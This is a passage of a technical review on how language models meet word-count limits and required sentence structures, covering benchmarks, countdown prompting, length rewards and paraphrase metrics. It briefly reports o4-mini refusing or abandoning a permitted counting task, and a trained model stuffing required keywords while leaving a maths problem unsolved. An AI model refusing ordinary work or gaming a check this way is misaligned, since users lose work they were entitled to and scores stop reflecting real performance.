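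The formula can also give a higher score to a model with a larger average error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost seven points higher than Doubao-1.5-Pro, although its lengths were off by 30 percent on average and Doubao's by 23 percent. The formula penalizes texts that are too long less than texts that are too short, and it limits the effect of extreme errors, such as those in Claude's texts for the 16-word target, which were off by 91 percent on average.

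### Why a short answer passes "at most"

A model can meet an upper limit without responding to the number at all. Suppose it ignores the length instruction and writes texts whose length L varies from task to task. Its success rates are then

exactly N: P(L = N)

from a to b: P(a ≤ L ≤ b)

at most N: P(L ≤ N)

at least N: P(L ≥ N)

If a model's ordinary answers are 300 to 500 words long, all of them satisfy "at most 1,000 words" and none satisfies "at least 1,000 words" or "exactly 1,000 words". The high score for "at most" would not show whether the model can count words.

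GPT-4o's LIFEBench scores fit this description at long lengths.

| Requested length | Equal to | At most | At least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 57.0 | 98.4 | 99.7 |
| 128 | 67.0 | 89.2 | 100.0 |
| 1,024 | 69.0 | 100.0 | 90.4 |
| 2,048 | 16.5 | 100.0 | 28.2 |
| 4,096 | 4.1 | 100.0 | 6.4 |
| 8,192 | 1.6 | 100.0 | 1.9 |

When asked for exactly 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 words, GPT-4o missed the target by an average of 43, 70 and 86 percent, respectively. If those texts were all too short, they averaged about 1,200 words at each target, so the number requested had almost no effect on their length. When the limit was "at most" 16,384 words, the answers averaged only about 650 words and still received a perfect score.

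At shorter lengths GPT-4o clearly responded to the requested word count, because answers of a single length could not have scored 57 or more at both 16 and 1,024 words. Its "at most" score was lowest at 128 words, where a full answer to many of the tasks would naturally be longer.

Upper limits are difficult when they fall below the length a model would otherwise write. Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.8 on "at most 16 words" and 99.9 on "at most 1,024". Lower limits are difficult when they exceed that length, and nearly every model met them easily up to 512 words. This could also explain why GPT-3.5 did better on minimum than on maximum word counts in CoDI-Eval, if most of those limits were small compared with an ordinary answer.

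A tight limit can still influence length, almost as a target would. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) set limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 words, and GPT-4o's answers averaged 45, 92, 140 and 185 words, 7 to 10 percent below the limit. Under a 1,000-word limit, length depended largely on the model, and averages ranged from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Where length control breaks down

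For most models in LIFEBench, "equal to" scores held up for short texts and fell sharply between 512 and 4,096 words. GPT-4o's score fell at 2,048 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell earlier, from 67.4 at 256 words to 37.0 at 1,024, and then partly recovered. o3-mini's score held up longest, at 77.8 for 1,024 words and 66.9 for 4,096, but dropped to 16.7 at 8,192.

No model scored above 40 at 8,192 words. At that length, more than a tenth of responses on average ended early or were refusals. Scores were even lower in a test with targets of 16,384 and 32,768 words. At 16,384 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best "equal to" score, 26.9, and o3-mini scored 1.3.

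Some of these failures were unavoidable. Several models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, could produce no more than 8,192 tokens in one response. English text usually needs more tokens than words, so an answer of 8,192 English words would not have fit within that limit. The output limit does not explain GPT-4o's failure, because GPT-4o could write 16,384 tokens and stopped far short of that.

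LongWriter-GLM4-9B, a version of GLM-4-9B fine-tuned to write long texts, had a higher "equal to" score than the original model at 8,192 words (33.7 compared with 1.6) but a lower one at 16 words (35.6 compared with 52.6). The fine-tuning evidently encouraged longer writing more than it taught the model to control length.

Scores also varied by task. Summaries scored lowest for 19 of the 26 models, especially when they had to be short. The source documents for these tasks were 10,000 words or longer, and the length of the input seems to be part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues cut some of the same documents to different lengths and asked the models to continue them. For 21 models, length control got markedly worse as the input grew. Nearly all the models also did worse in Chinese than in English, mostly because they wrote too much.

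### Upper limits and the models of 2026

All the models in LIFEBench date from 2025 or earlier. More recent models still break upper limits when a task gives them a lot to cover, as Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) found in *MA-Bench*. They gave 20 models packets of ten to twelve documents about a fictional military crisis and asked for a planning brief of at most 3,000 words. The software cut off anything beyond the limit before grading, but the researchers also recorded each brief's full length.

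| Model | Average length in words | Briefs over 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,819 | 10 of 30 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 3,315 | 23 of 30 |
| Grok 4.6 | 3,341 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |

Across all 20 models, 289 of the 660 briefs in the main test, or 44 percent, exceeded the limit. The more capable model in a family did not always stay within the limit more often. Claude Sonnet 5 did so every time, while Claude Opus 5 rarely did.

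GPT-6 Astra's briefs averaged 7,084 words without a limit, so it had to shorten them by about two thirds. GPT-5.4 made a similar cut, from 5,898 words to 2,111. Neither model ever exceeded the limit. GPT-4o passed without having to make such a cut, because its ordinary answers were already short enough.

Staying under a word limit takes less precision than hitting an exact count. GPT-6 Astra's 50 briefs ranged from 2,146 to 2,504 words, so even the longest was 496 words under the 3,000-word limit. On LIFEBench's scale, a brief of average length for this set would score 100 for "at most 3,000 words" but 33 for "exactly 3,000 words". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not ask for an exact length, so their results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra could have come closer to 3,000 words.

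The choice between a graded score and a strict check matters just as much here. Claude Opus 5's briefs were, on average, 22 percent too long. A brief of that length would still earn 65 points for "at most 3,000 words" on LIFEBench's scale, but a submission system that rejected anything over the limit would have accepted only three of the 30 briefs.

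## Why models miscount and what corrects it

Language models write tokens instead of words, have no exact counter, and cannot revise what they have written. Researchers have blamed each of these for wrong lengths, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 point mainly to the missing counter. Models keep a running count, but it is approximate and becomes less accurate as the text grows. The remedies that work best put an exact count in the text, where the model can read it.

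### Tokens that do not match words

A word can take several tokens, but this mismatch doesn't seem to cause most of the errors. If it did, models should control tokens better than words. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, gave three small models targets of 100 to 400 words and 100 to 400 tokens. The average error was smaller for words in six of the eight combinations of model and task. When Llama 3.1 8B summarized US government reports, it missed word targets by 33 words on average and token targets by 109 tokens, even though 400 words is longer than 400 tokens. People often mention word counts in writing and almost never mention token counts, so models have probably had more chance to learn what "400 words" means.

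*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on lists of common words such as "beach" and "door", each of which was a single token, so words and tokens matched. When asked how many words a list contained, the model was right only 5, 25 and 0 percent of the time at three odd lengths. A probe, which is a simple statistical model trained to read information from a language model's internal state, recovered the right number in at least 75 percent of lists at every length. The count was therefore available inside the model but often did not reach the answer.

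Tokens matter more for counting letters than for counting words, because a token does not show its spelling. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) cites earlier work in which single-character tokens and written counting steps together raised letter-counting accuracy from under 10 percent to between 90 and 98 percent. Counting words does not require the spelling, so this result is weak evidence about word limits.

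### An approximate internal count

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku counts in a task that it does well. Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model that trains on them has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths of 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly. It works roughly as follows:

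1. It adds up the character lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
2. It estimates the width of the earlier lines in a similar way.
3. It compares the two numbers to estimate how many characters remain.
4. It compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write, and starts a new line if the word will not fit.

The running character count begins as a rough estimate. Several attention heads, the parts of a model that gather information from earlier tokens, in effect multiply the number of tokens in the line by an average length of about four characters. They then adjust the result if the tokens are longer or shorter than average, and heads in the next layer make it more precise.

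The resulting count is good but inexact. Probes that read it from Haiku's internal state had a typical error of about five characters. Each internal feature that represents the count responds to a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and these ranges are wider for positions later in the line.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed the count directly. Replacing the internal signal for one position with the average signal for another changed whether Haiku broke the line. In a similar experiment in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), removing the part of the internal state that holds the count raised the line-breaking error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150, and had a smaller effect on narrower lines. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compares several open models and concludes that size alone does not determine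 how well a model breaks lines.

The count also depends on cues about where to start. In listings of code changes, the characters "@@" mark where a new count might begin. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, attention heads that normally attend to the last line break also attended to "@@", and Haiku no longer reliably predicted the next break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had a moderate effect. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code.

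A model can be off by five characters, about one short word, and still break a line correctly unless the next word almost exactly fills the space. An exact word count leaves no room for such an error. Gurnee and colleagues studied characters in short lines, so their results do not show how a model counts the words of an essay, but the widening ranges match what happens when models estimate the length of longer texts.

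Xiao and colleagues measured this by having the three models write 1,000 summaries with random targets of 100 to 400 tokens. Each model was then given its own summaries and estimated their length. For all three, the error grew with the length of the text, whether length was measured in tokens, words or sentences. Some growth is unavoidable, since a constant error of 10 percent means 10 tokens in a text of 100 and 40 in a text of 400. But a user who wants an exact length needs the absolute error to stay below one at any length.

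Models also miscount short texts. Xie and Lee asked eleven models for the length of single sentences. Accuracy was at least 95 percent for sentences of one or two words but averaged below 20 percent for sentences of ten words. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the prompt asked for the number of "tokens" while the correct answer was the number of words.

*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* offers a simple mathematical account of counting with and without written steps. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) treats a count without steps as one noisy estimate, whose noise grows in proportion to the true number N. The answer is right if the estimate falls within half a unit of N. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σN, then

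P(correct without steps) = 2Φ(1 / (2σN)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A model that writes out its steps instead has a small chance γ of an error at each one. In simplified form,

P(correct with steps) = (1 − γ)ᴺ

The table shows what these formulas give, in percent, for the illustrative values σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01.

| Number to count | One estimate | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
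| 5 | 68 | 95 |
| 10 | 38 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 | 82 |
| 50 | 8 | 61 |

Both formulas fit the accuracy of models that counted items in long texts, although a good fit does not prove that errors at different steps are independent. The formulas show why writing down a count helps so much and why it can still fail on long texts.

### Countdown markers

Xie and Lee's method moves the count from the model's internal state into the text. They call it CAPEL, short for Countdown-Aided Prompting for Exact Length, and it needs only a prompt. For a text of N words, the prompt tells the model to:

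1. write the number N as a marker and attach one word to it;
2. lower the number by one and attach the next word;
3. continue down to 1, then write 0 and stop.

The prompt includes this example with five words:

`<5>Hello, <4>world! <3>How's <2>everything? <1>Great. <0>`

Software then removes the markers. At each step the model only has to read the last number and subtract one, which is as easy at the 900th word as at the ninth. Counting down in larger steps would use fewer markers, but the model would again have to keep track of several words internally. Tian and colleagues used the same principle when they trained GPT-2 to keep a running total of syllables while writing lyrics.

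Xie and Lee tested the countdown by asking models for coherent text on any subject with exactly N words, or N characters in Chinese, for N from 1 to 1,000. The table gives the exact-match percentage for most of the models.

| Model | English, plain request | English, countdown | Chinese, plain request | Chinese, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9 | 94.2 | 1.8 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7 | 86.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
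| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 83.1 | 0.5 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 78.0 | 0.7 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.3 | 75.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 72.1 | 0.5 | 78.0 |
| o4-mini | 41.6 | 51.2 | 72.3 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.6 | 38.9 | 0.6 | 6.0 |

With the countdown, six of these eight models went from almost always failing in English to usually succeeding. The Chinese results are much less consistent, possibly because a Chinese token can cover more than one character, which makes it harder to attach exactly one character to each marker. Xie and Lee did not test this explanation.

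With the reasoning model o4-mini, the method raised exact match in English by almost ten points, but it also raised the average error from 4 to 48 percent of the requested length. Xie and Lee found that the model sometimes refused the task or stopped after a few markers. They suspect that the countdown resembled a request to reveal its hidden reasoning, which OpenAI's models are instructed to decline.

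### Quality, drafts and revision

Letting the model write on any subject makes the test easy, because it can write whatever fits the count. Xie and Lee also used MT-Bench-LI, in which the model must answer a question in an exact number of words. The target lengths come from answers by three older models. For GPT-4.1 with the countdown, Xie and Lee report an exact match of 96.3 percent in one place in their text and 74.9 percent in another, and both of their result tables give 74.9. The lower figure is therefore safer to use, and if it is right, their headline claim of more than 95 percent on this benchmark is wrong.

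They also compared the countdown with repeated attempts. One version generated candidate answers and accepted or rejected each by a fixed rule. Another dropped the rule and kept all earlier attempts in the conversation. They used o4-mini to score quality on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

| Method with GPT-4.1 | Exact match (%) | Average number of extra rounds | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 9.7 | 0 | 4.84 |
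| Countdown | 74.9 | 0 | 4.06 |
| Draft first, then countdown | 66.9 | 0 | 5.33 |
| Repeated attempts with an acceptance rule | 32.0 | 11.6 | 4.23 |
| Repeated attempts with earlier ones kept | 67.4 | 8.2 | 5.78 |

The countdown lowered GPT-4.1's quality score by almost 0.8 points. In the draft-first version, the model writes an unconstrained answer and then rewrites it with the countdown in the same response. Exact match was eight points lower than with the countdown alone, but quality was higher than with the plain request. Much of the quality loss therefore seems to come from planning an answer and counting it at the same time.

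In Xie and Lee's scores, keeping earlier attempts gave higher quality and a slightly higher exact match than drafting first, which contradicts their claim that drafting first beats all the repeated-attempt methods on quality. The advantage of drafting first is that it needs one call to the model instead of about nine.

GPT-4.1 was also among the models whose answers lost the most quality. Quality fell for six of the ten models that Xie and Lee tested with the countdown and rose for the other four, including all three Qwen3 models. Qwen3-8B's exact match rose from 2.3 to 40.6 percent, but its average error grew from 23 to 464 words, so a few of its answers must have missed the requested length by an enormous margin.

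A model can write to an exact word count without revising if the number of words remaining is visible. With a countdown, GPT-4.1 hit 94 percent of targets up to 1,000 words while writing from left to right. This bears on the explanation Sun and colleagues offered in 2023, that a model miscounts because it writes from left to right and cannot revise. Revision helps when the model has no visible count, as the repeated attempts show, and it also improves answers at a fixed length.

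The countdown is less effective on very long texts. On LIFEBench's exact targets, which range from 16 to 8,192 words or characters, it raised GPT-4.1's exact-match rate from 4.5 to 39.1 percent. Four of seven models stayed above 60 percent up to a length of 256, but success declined beyond that. The method also adds a marker for every word, so a long text takes longer to generate and costs more.

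### Exact counts at the end of each sentence

In Xiao and colleagues' method, software does the counting instead of the model. When a sentence ends, the software pauses the model, counts the text so far and inserts the total. The model then continues with that total in its context. The prompt explains what the number means, and the user can choose to count tokens, words or sentences. Unlike constrained decoding, this method changes only the text that the model reads, not the rule for choosing the next token.

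The table gives Qwen3-8B's success rates in percent. Sentence counts had to be exact, while word and token counts could be off by up to ten.

| Task and unit | Plain request | With inserted counts | With inserted counts and a worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports, sentences | 35.6 | 79.5 | 94.8 |
| Government reports, words | 6.1 | 47.5 | 17.3 |
| Government reports, tokens | 15.2 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
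| Biographies, sentences | 26.4 | 97.9 | 98.5 |
| Biographies, words | 8.6 | 73.7 | 53.2 |
| Biographies, tokens | 8.7 | 66.0 | 70.5 |

Models did best with sentence targets because the total inserted after each sentence removes all the counting. A model asked for 20 sentences can stop when the total reaches 20. With a word target, the model still has to make the last sentence the right length without a count, so it has to keep track of perhaps 20 words instead of 400. A worked example helped with sentence targets but often hurt with word targets.

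The position of the counts also matters, and interrupting a sentence with one seems to disturb the writing. Xiao and colleagues built their own version of MarkerGen, an earlier method that puts length information inside sentences. On the government reports, it produced the right number of sentences 38.6 percent of the time. Its summaries also read worse, scoring 4.29 for quality with token targets, against 4.84 for counts at sentence ends.

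Quality barely changed for summaries and biographies but fell on ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations. Qwen3-8B's answers dropped from 7.83 to 6.78 with token targets and from 8.06 to 7.50 with word targets. The model sometimes filled the required length regardless of how well the text answered the question. Xiao and colleagues corrected this by fine-tuning the model on its own responses, with the counts inserted and each target changed to match the response's length. Quality then rose to about 8 for all three units. The share of responses with exactly the requested number of sentences fell from 91 to 79 percent, still well above the 49 percent from a plain request.

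Fine-tuning without inserted counts needed at least four times as many training steps to reach similar control of token counts, presumably because the model had to learn to count as well as to use the count.

The method requires access to the generation process, so a person who only types into a chat window cannot use it. Pausing the generation of one text can also delay others, because servers usually generate many texts at once.

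### Training with a length reward

LARFT trains the model to control length without any markers. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, combined reinforcement learning with an exercise in which the model counts its own texts. If the target is c words and the model writes L words, the reward is

R = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

If the target is 100 words, an answer of 90 or 110 words gets a reward of 0.9, and one of 200 or more gets 0. The model writes four answers to each request, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

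The self-counting exercise reuses these answers. A program attaches a question about the number of words in an answer, and the model trains on the true count. Even an answer that missed its target by 80 words is therefore a correct example. The exercise's weight is highest at the start of training and falls to zero by the end.

Zhang and colleagues trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 8,732 requests for 10 to 4,000 words. They report an average gain of 20.92 points on three length benchmarks and an average loss of 1.45 points on four general ones. The first average combines scores out of 100 on two benchmarks with the fall in average error, measured in words, on the third. On the two scored benchmarks alone, the average gain is about 25 points.

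The average loss is small, but Llama 3.1 8B lost much more. Zhang and colleagues put the largest fall in general knowledge and reasoning at 2.02 points, yet their results show this model dropping from 82.49 to 74.52 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. It also lost 4.5 points on IFEval. The other three models lost at most 2.4 points on any general benchmark, and Qwen2.5-7B improved on three of the four.

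When Zhang and colleagues trained models only on the self-counting exercise, LIFEBench scores hardly changed, going from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama 3.2 3B. Doing the exercise before reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 3.9 points over the length reward alone. Running both together added another 3.0 points. This fits the finding from lists of single-token words that a model can hold a good count internally and not use it.

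Ordinary fine-tuning on texts of the right length lowered Qwen2.5-7B's LIFEBench score from 53.8 to 30.1, while the length reward alone raised it to 70.9 and LARFT raised it to 80.6. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop. The long texts may have dominated the training, and fine-tuning uses only correct answers, so the model never learns where a length becomes wrong. Long texts did not dominate the training of the fine-tuned GPT-2 of 2023, since all its targets were between 2 and 10 words.

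LARFT brings lengths closer to the target but does not make them exact. After training, Qwen2.5-7B still missed LIFEBench's targets by 10.8 percent on average, or about 54 words in a text of 500. The reward does little to push the model toward the exact length, because an answer of 999 words to a request for 1,000 already scores 0.999.

### Reasoning models and code

A reasoning model can draft a text, number its words and correct it before it answers. The best evidence that this helps comes from models whose reasoning can be turned on and off. When plainly asked for a specific number of words between 1 and 1,000, Qwen3-32B hit the exact length 5.6 percent of the time with reasoning and 0.6 percent without it. OpenAI's o4-mini, which always reasons, reached 41.6 percent in the same test, compared with 1.9 percent for GPT-4.1.

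Other reasoning models gained less or became worse. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.1 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, but on MT-Bench-LI it scored 4.0 percent and DeepSeek-V3 scored 8.6. Qwen3-4B's average error was 16 times the requested length with reasoning on, and about equal to the requested length with reasoning off. Reasoning lets a model count before it answers, but the model still has to do the counting and then copy the result faithfully into the answer.

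Copying can fail even when the counting is correct. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a test in which six models counted letters in words such as "raspberry". The models often listed the letters correctly in their reasoning but still gave the wrong total.

Models are not much better at controlling the length of their reasoning. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B averaged 433 tokens of reasoning when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. The length depended mostly on the problem. To limit the cost, a developer has to cut the reasoning off at a fixed number of tokens.

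A model that can run code does not need to count words itself. It can write a draft, pass it to a one-line program, read the exact number of words and revise until the number is right. This combines CAPEL's visible count with repeated attempts. But the program must define a word as the checker does. Zhan and colleagues' checker counts a dash with a space on each side and the symbol that marks a heading as words, so a model whose program ignored punctuation would get some answers wrong.

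Published scores suggest that such tools usually help but can also do harm. Wizwand's *Instruction Following on Instruction Following tasks*, a collection of benchmark results, lists January 2026 scores for a standard mode and a second mode that probably lets the model run code in a sandbox.

| Model | Standard mode | Second mode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.3 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
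| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.3 | 72.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 65.0 | 68.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 73.0 | 61.3 |

Four of the five models improved, by 4 to 14 points, while MiniMax-M2 lost almost 12. These scores cover many kinds of instruction, so they don't show how much of the gain came from exact counts. The benefit should be larger for word limits than for most instructions, because a program can check length completely. A model can still fail to use the program or to revise after reading the result.

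### Does training carry over to new constraints?

LARFT both trains and tests a model on length. A developer would prefer training that also improves how well the model follows constraints it wasn't trained on. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to measure this. It contains 58 kinds of constraint that do not appear in IFEval, such as including an exact number of numerals or keeping a ratio of two statements to every question. Of its 300 prompts, 256 contain one constraint and 44 contain two, according to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026).

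Pyatkin and colleagues raised Tülu 3's IFEval score with reinforcement learning on the 25 IFEval constraints and 29 more that they wrote. The improvement carried over to the unfamiliar constraints of IFBench, where the model's score rose from 28.9 to 45.9 percent, or 44.6 in their detailed results. But the model still failed more than half of the time on IFBench, compared with 8 percent of the time on IFEval.

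The next table breaks down these results as success rates in percent, starting with the version of Tülu 3 that the training built on.

| Group of constraints | In the training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Yes | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| Length | Yes | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| Formatting | No | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| Manipulating words | No | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| Manipulating sentences | No | 13.3 | 36.7 |
| Counting | No | 45.3 | 53.1 |

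Counting improved least, by about eight points, while word manipulation improved by 41. Training can apparently teach a model to follow unusual instructions more easily than it can teach it to count reliably. A version that started from the untuned Qwen2.5-7B and wrote out its reasoning reached 67.7 percent on counting. This is consistent with the idea that written steps help, although the two versions also started from different models.

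The range of numbers used in training also matters. In one experiment, the maximum number of sentences allowed might be between 20 and 40 in training prompts but between 1 and 20 in the test. Models trained on a range separate from the test's did worse on IFEval than models trained on the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range alone, and often better. A developer who needs captions of 5 to 15 words should therefore include those lengths in training, since practice on longer texts may not be enough.

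The drop in quality that Yoon and colleagues measured also occurred here. Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Given a mathematics problem that also required certain keywords and at least 972 words, one trained model repeated the keywords without solving the problem. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a reward for answers that a separate model rated as good. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, so most of the earlier gain was lost.

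Yoon and colleagues found a better compromise with a corrected reward called CALIF. It raised constraint satisfaction by 7.7 points on average, less than half the gain from rewarding the constraints alone, but average quality stayed level. Among answers that went from failing the check to passing it, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and by 2.05 without it.

Rewards can also be based on detailed written criteria, which helps with constraints on content or style that a short program cannot check. *LIFT* (2026) describes two benchmarks from that year, AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints, in which experts wrote such criteria for each prompt. It reports that models trained on such criteria also improved on instruction-following benchmarks outside their training.

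Scores on IFBench have risen quickly since its release in July 2025, when most leading models scored below 50 percent. In Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent ranking, Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9 percent each. Models have become much better at these constraints, but the scores are weaker evidence of how well they follow unfamiliar ones than they were in 2025. Pyatkin and colleagues published their checkers and training constraints, so developers have had more than a year to train models on similar instructions, as they had done earlier with IFEval.

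## Paraphrasing into a required sentence structure

A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text but changes its words or structure. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives a pair with no words in common: "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do". In syntactically controlled paraphrasing, the user also specifies the structure, usually with an exemplar sentence, which can be on any subject. If the source is "The airport closed because a storm came" and the exemplar is "Because she was tired, Anna went home", a correct paraphrase is "Because a storm came, the airport closed".

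*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018) introduced a neural network for finely controlling the grammatical form of a paraphrase, which it said earlier methods could not do. *Syntax-guided Controlled Generation of Paraphrases* (2020) let the user choose how much detail to copy from the structure of an example sentence. Sun and colleagues mention uses such as more varied dialogue and test questions. Their 2023 results are good evidence that AESOP, a specialised model with 140 million parameters, follows a required structure better than ChatGPT, but weak evidence that it keeps the meaning better.

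### Measuring structure and meaning

A parser is a program that analyses a sentence as a tree, with the whole sentence at the top, phrases below it and single words at the bottom. A full tree fixes the number of words and the part of speech of each, which is more than most users want to prescribe. Sun and colleagues therefore pruned the trees and kept only the root and the two levels below it. The exemplar about Anna becomes

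`(ROOT (S (SBAR) (,) (NP) (VP) (.)))`

This describes a sentence (S) that consists of a subordinate clause (SBAR), a comma, a noun phrase (NP), a verb phrase (VP) and a full stop. The source sentence becomes `(ROOT (S (NP) (VP) (.)))`, since pruning removes the "because" clause inside its verb phrase.

The tree edit distance is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one tree into another, where each edit adds, deletes or relabels one node. The source is two edits from the exemplar because it lacks the subordinate clause and the comma at the top level.

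To score meaning, Sun and colleagues used several measures of word overlap with a reference paraphrase. BLEU, the best known, counts shared sequences of one to four words:

BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. B is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. If the output is shorter, B is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number in the output. Papers usually multiply the score by 100.

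Suppose the reference is "Because a storm came, the airport closed" and the output is "Because of a storm, the airport closed". If punctuation marks count as words and capitals are ignored, the output has p₁ = 8/9, p₂ = 5/8, p₃ = 3/7 and p₄ = 2/6. Its BLEU is 53. The table compares it with two other outputs.

| Output | Edits from the exemplar | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Because of a storm, the airport closed. | 1 | 53 |
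| The airport closed because a storm came. | 2 | 46 |
| Since a gale arrived, the airfield shut. | 0 | 0 |

Only the last output has the right structure, and it keeps the meaning, but it scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. An unchanged copy of the source scores 46. BLEU pools matches across a whole test set, so a published score is rarely zero, but outputs like this one still lower it. Word overlap can also be high when the meaning is wrong. Wahle points out that deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning, yet in word overlap this counts as only one missing word.

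### ChatGPT against AESOP

Sun and colleagues used two datasets. ParaNMT-small comes from a large collection of machine-translated paraphrases, and QQPPos consists of questions from the website Quora. Each item contains a source, an exemplar and a reference that is supposed to share the exemplar's structure. ChatGPT received one of three prompts:

- **Direct:** paraphrase the source, with no structure requested.
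- **Exemplar:** paraphrase the source so that it uses the structure of the exemplar.
- **Description:** paraphrase the source into a given pruned tree, which ChatGPT had explained in words beforehand.

ChatGPT did best with five worked examples in the prompt, so the results below use five. Sun and colleagues left out LLaMA and Alpaca, which mostly repeated the source or wrote little that made sense. METEOR, another overlap measure, also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches. Lower distances are better.

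| Dataset | System | BLEU | METEOR | Edits from exemplar | Edits from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaNMT-small | ChatGPT, direct | 10.8 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| ParaNMT-small | ChatGPT, exemplar | 14.3 | 30.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| ParaNMT-small | ChatGPT, description | 13.6 | 27.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| ParaNMT-small | AESOP | 22.9 | 32.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| QQPPos | ChatGPT, direct | 6.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
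| QQPPos | ChatGPT, exemplar | 10.5 | 25.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| QQPPos | ChatGPT, description | 9.0 | 26.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| QQPPos | AESOP | 47.3 | 49.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

ChatGPT's paraphrases were only 0.3 to 0.4 edits closer to the required structure when it was shown an exemplar than when it was given no structure to follow. AESOP's paraphrases were another 0.7 edits closer on ParaNMT-small and 1.1 edits closer on QQPPos.

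These averages also give a lower bound on how often AESOP produced the required structure. Every sentence with the wrong structure is at least one edit away, so if the average distance is d, at least a fraction 1 − d of the outputs match exactly. AESOP therefore matched the exemplar's pruned tree in at least about half of its outputs on ParaNMT-small and at least about 70 percent on QQPPos. ChatGPT's averages are above 1, so they don't show whether any of its outputs matched.

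AESOP builds on BART, a model that reads one text and writes another. *Syntactically Robust Training on Partially-Observed Data for Open Information Extraction* (2023) describes its input as the source sentence, the source's full tree and the pruned target tree. AESOP writes the target tree first and then the paraphrase, so it can read the structure before it begins the sentence, much as a countdown lets a model read how many words remain. AESOP also learned from pairs of sentences with their trees, whereas ChatGPT had only five examples.

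With the exemplar prompt, ChatGPT sometimes copied the exemplar's meaning as well as its structure. In the airport example, this would produce a sentence about someone who was tired. Such an output can get a perfect tree distance of zero, as a word-for-word copy of the exemplar would. Sun and colleagues do not report how often this happened, or how many outputs had both the right structure and the right meaning.

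Sun and colleagues introduced the description prompt to prevent this error, because it contains no second sentence whose meaning could end up in the paraphrase. But the descriptions hardly helped ChatGPT follow the structure. On QQPPos, its sentences were on average exactly as far from the exemplar as when the prompt asked for no structure. They conclude that ChatGPT is better at imitating a structure than at applying one described abstractly.

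The descriptions were poor, however. One listed only a noun phrase and a verb phrase, which most English statements have. Another, for the tree of a question such as "Why did Anna leave?", wrongly placed a subordinate clause before the main clause. The experiment therefore shows that an exemplar worked better than ChatGPT's own explanations, but a careful description by a grammarian might have done better.

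### What word overlap rewards

AESOP was trained on the same kind of data the references came from, so it could learn their typical wording. ChatGPT could not, and BLEU lowers its score for using different but equally good words. This explanation fits the results on ParaNMT-small well, where AESOP leads by 8.6 points on BLEU but by only 2 on METEOR, which accepts synonyms. On QQPPos, AESOP still leads by 24 points on METEOR, so synonyms alone do not explain its lead there.

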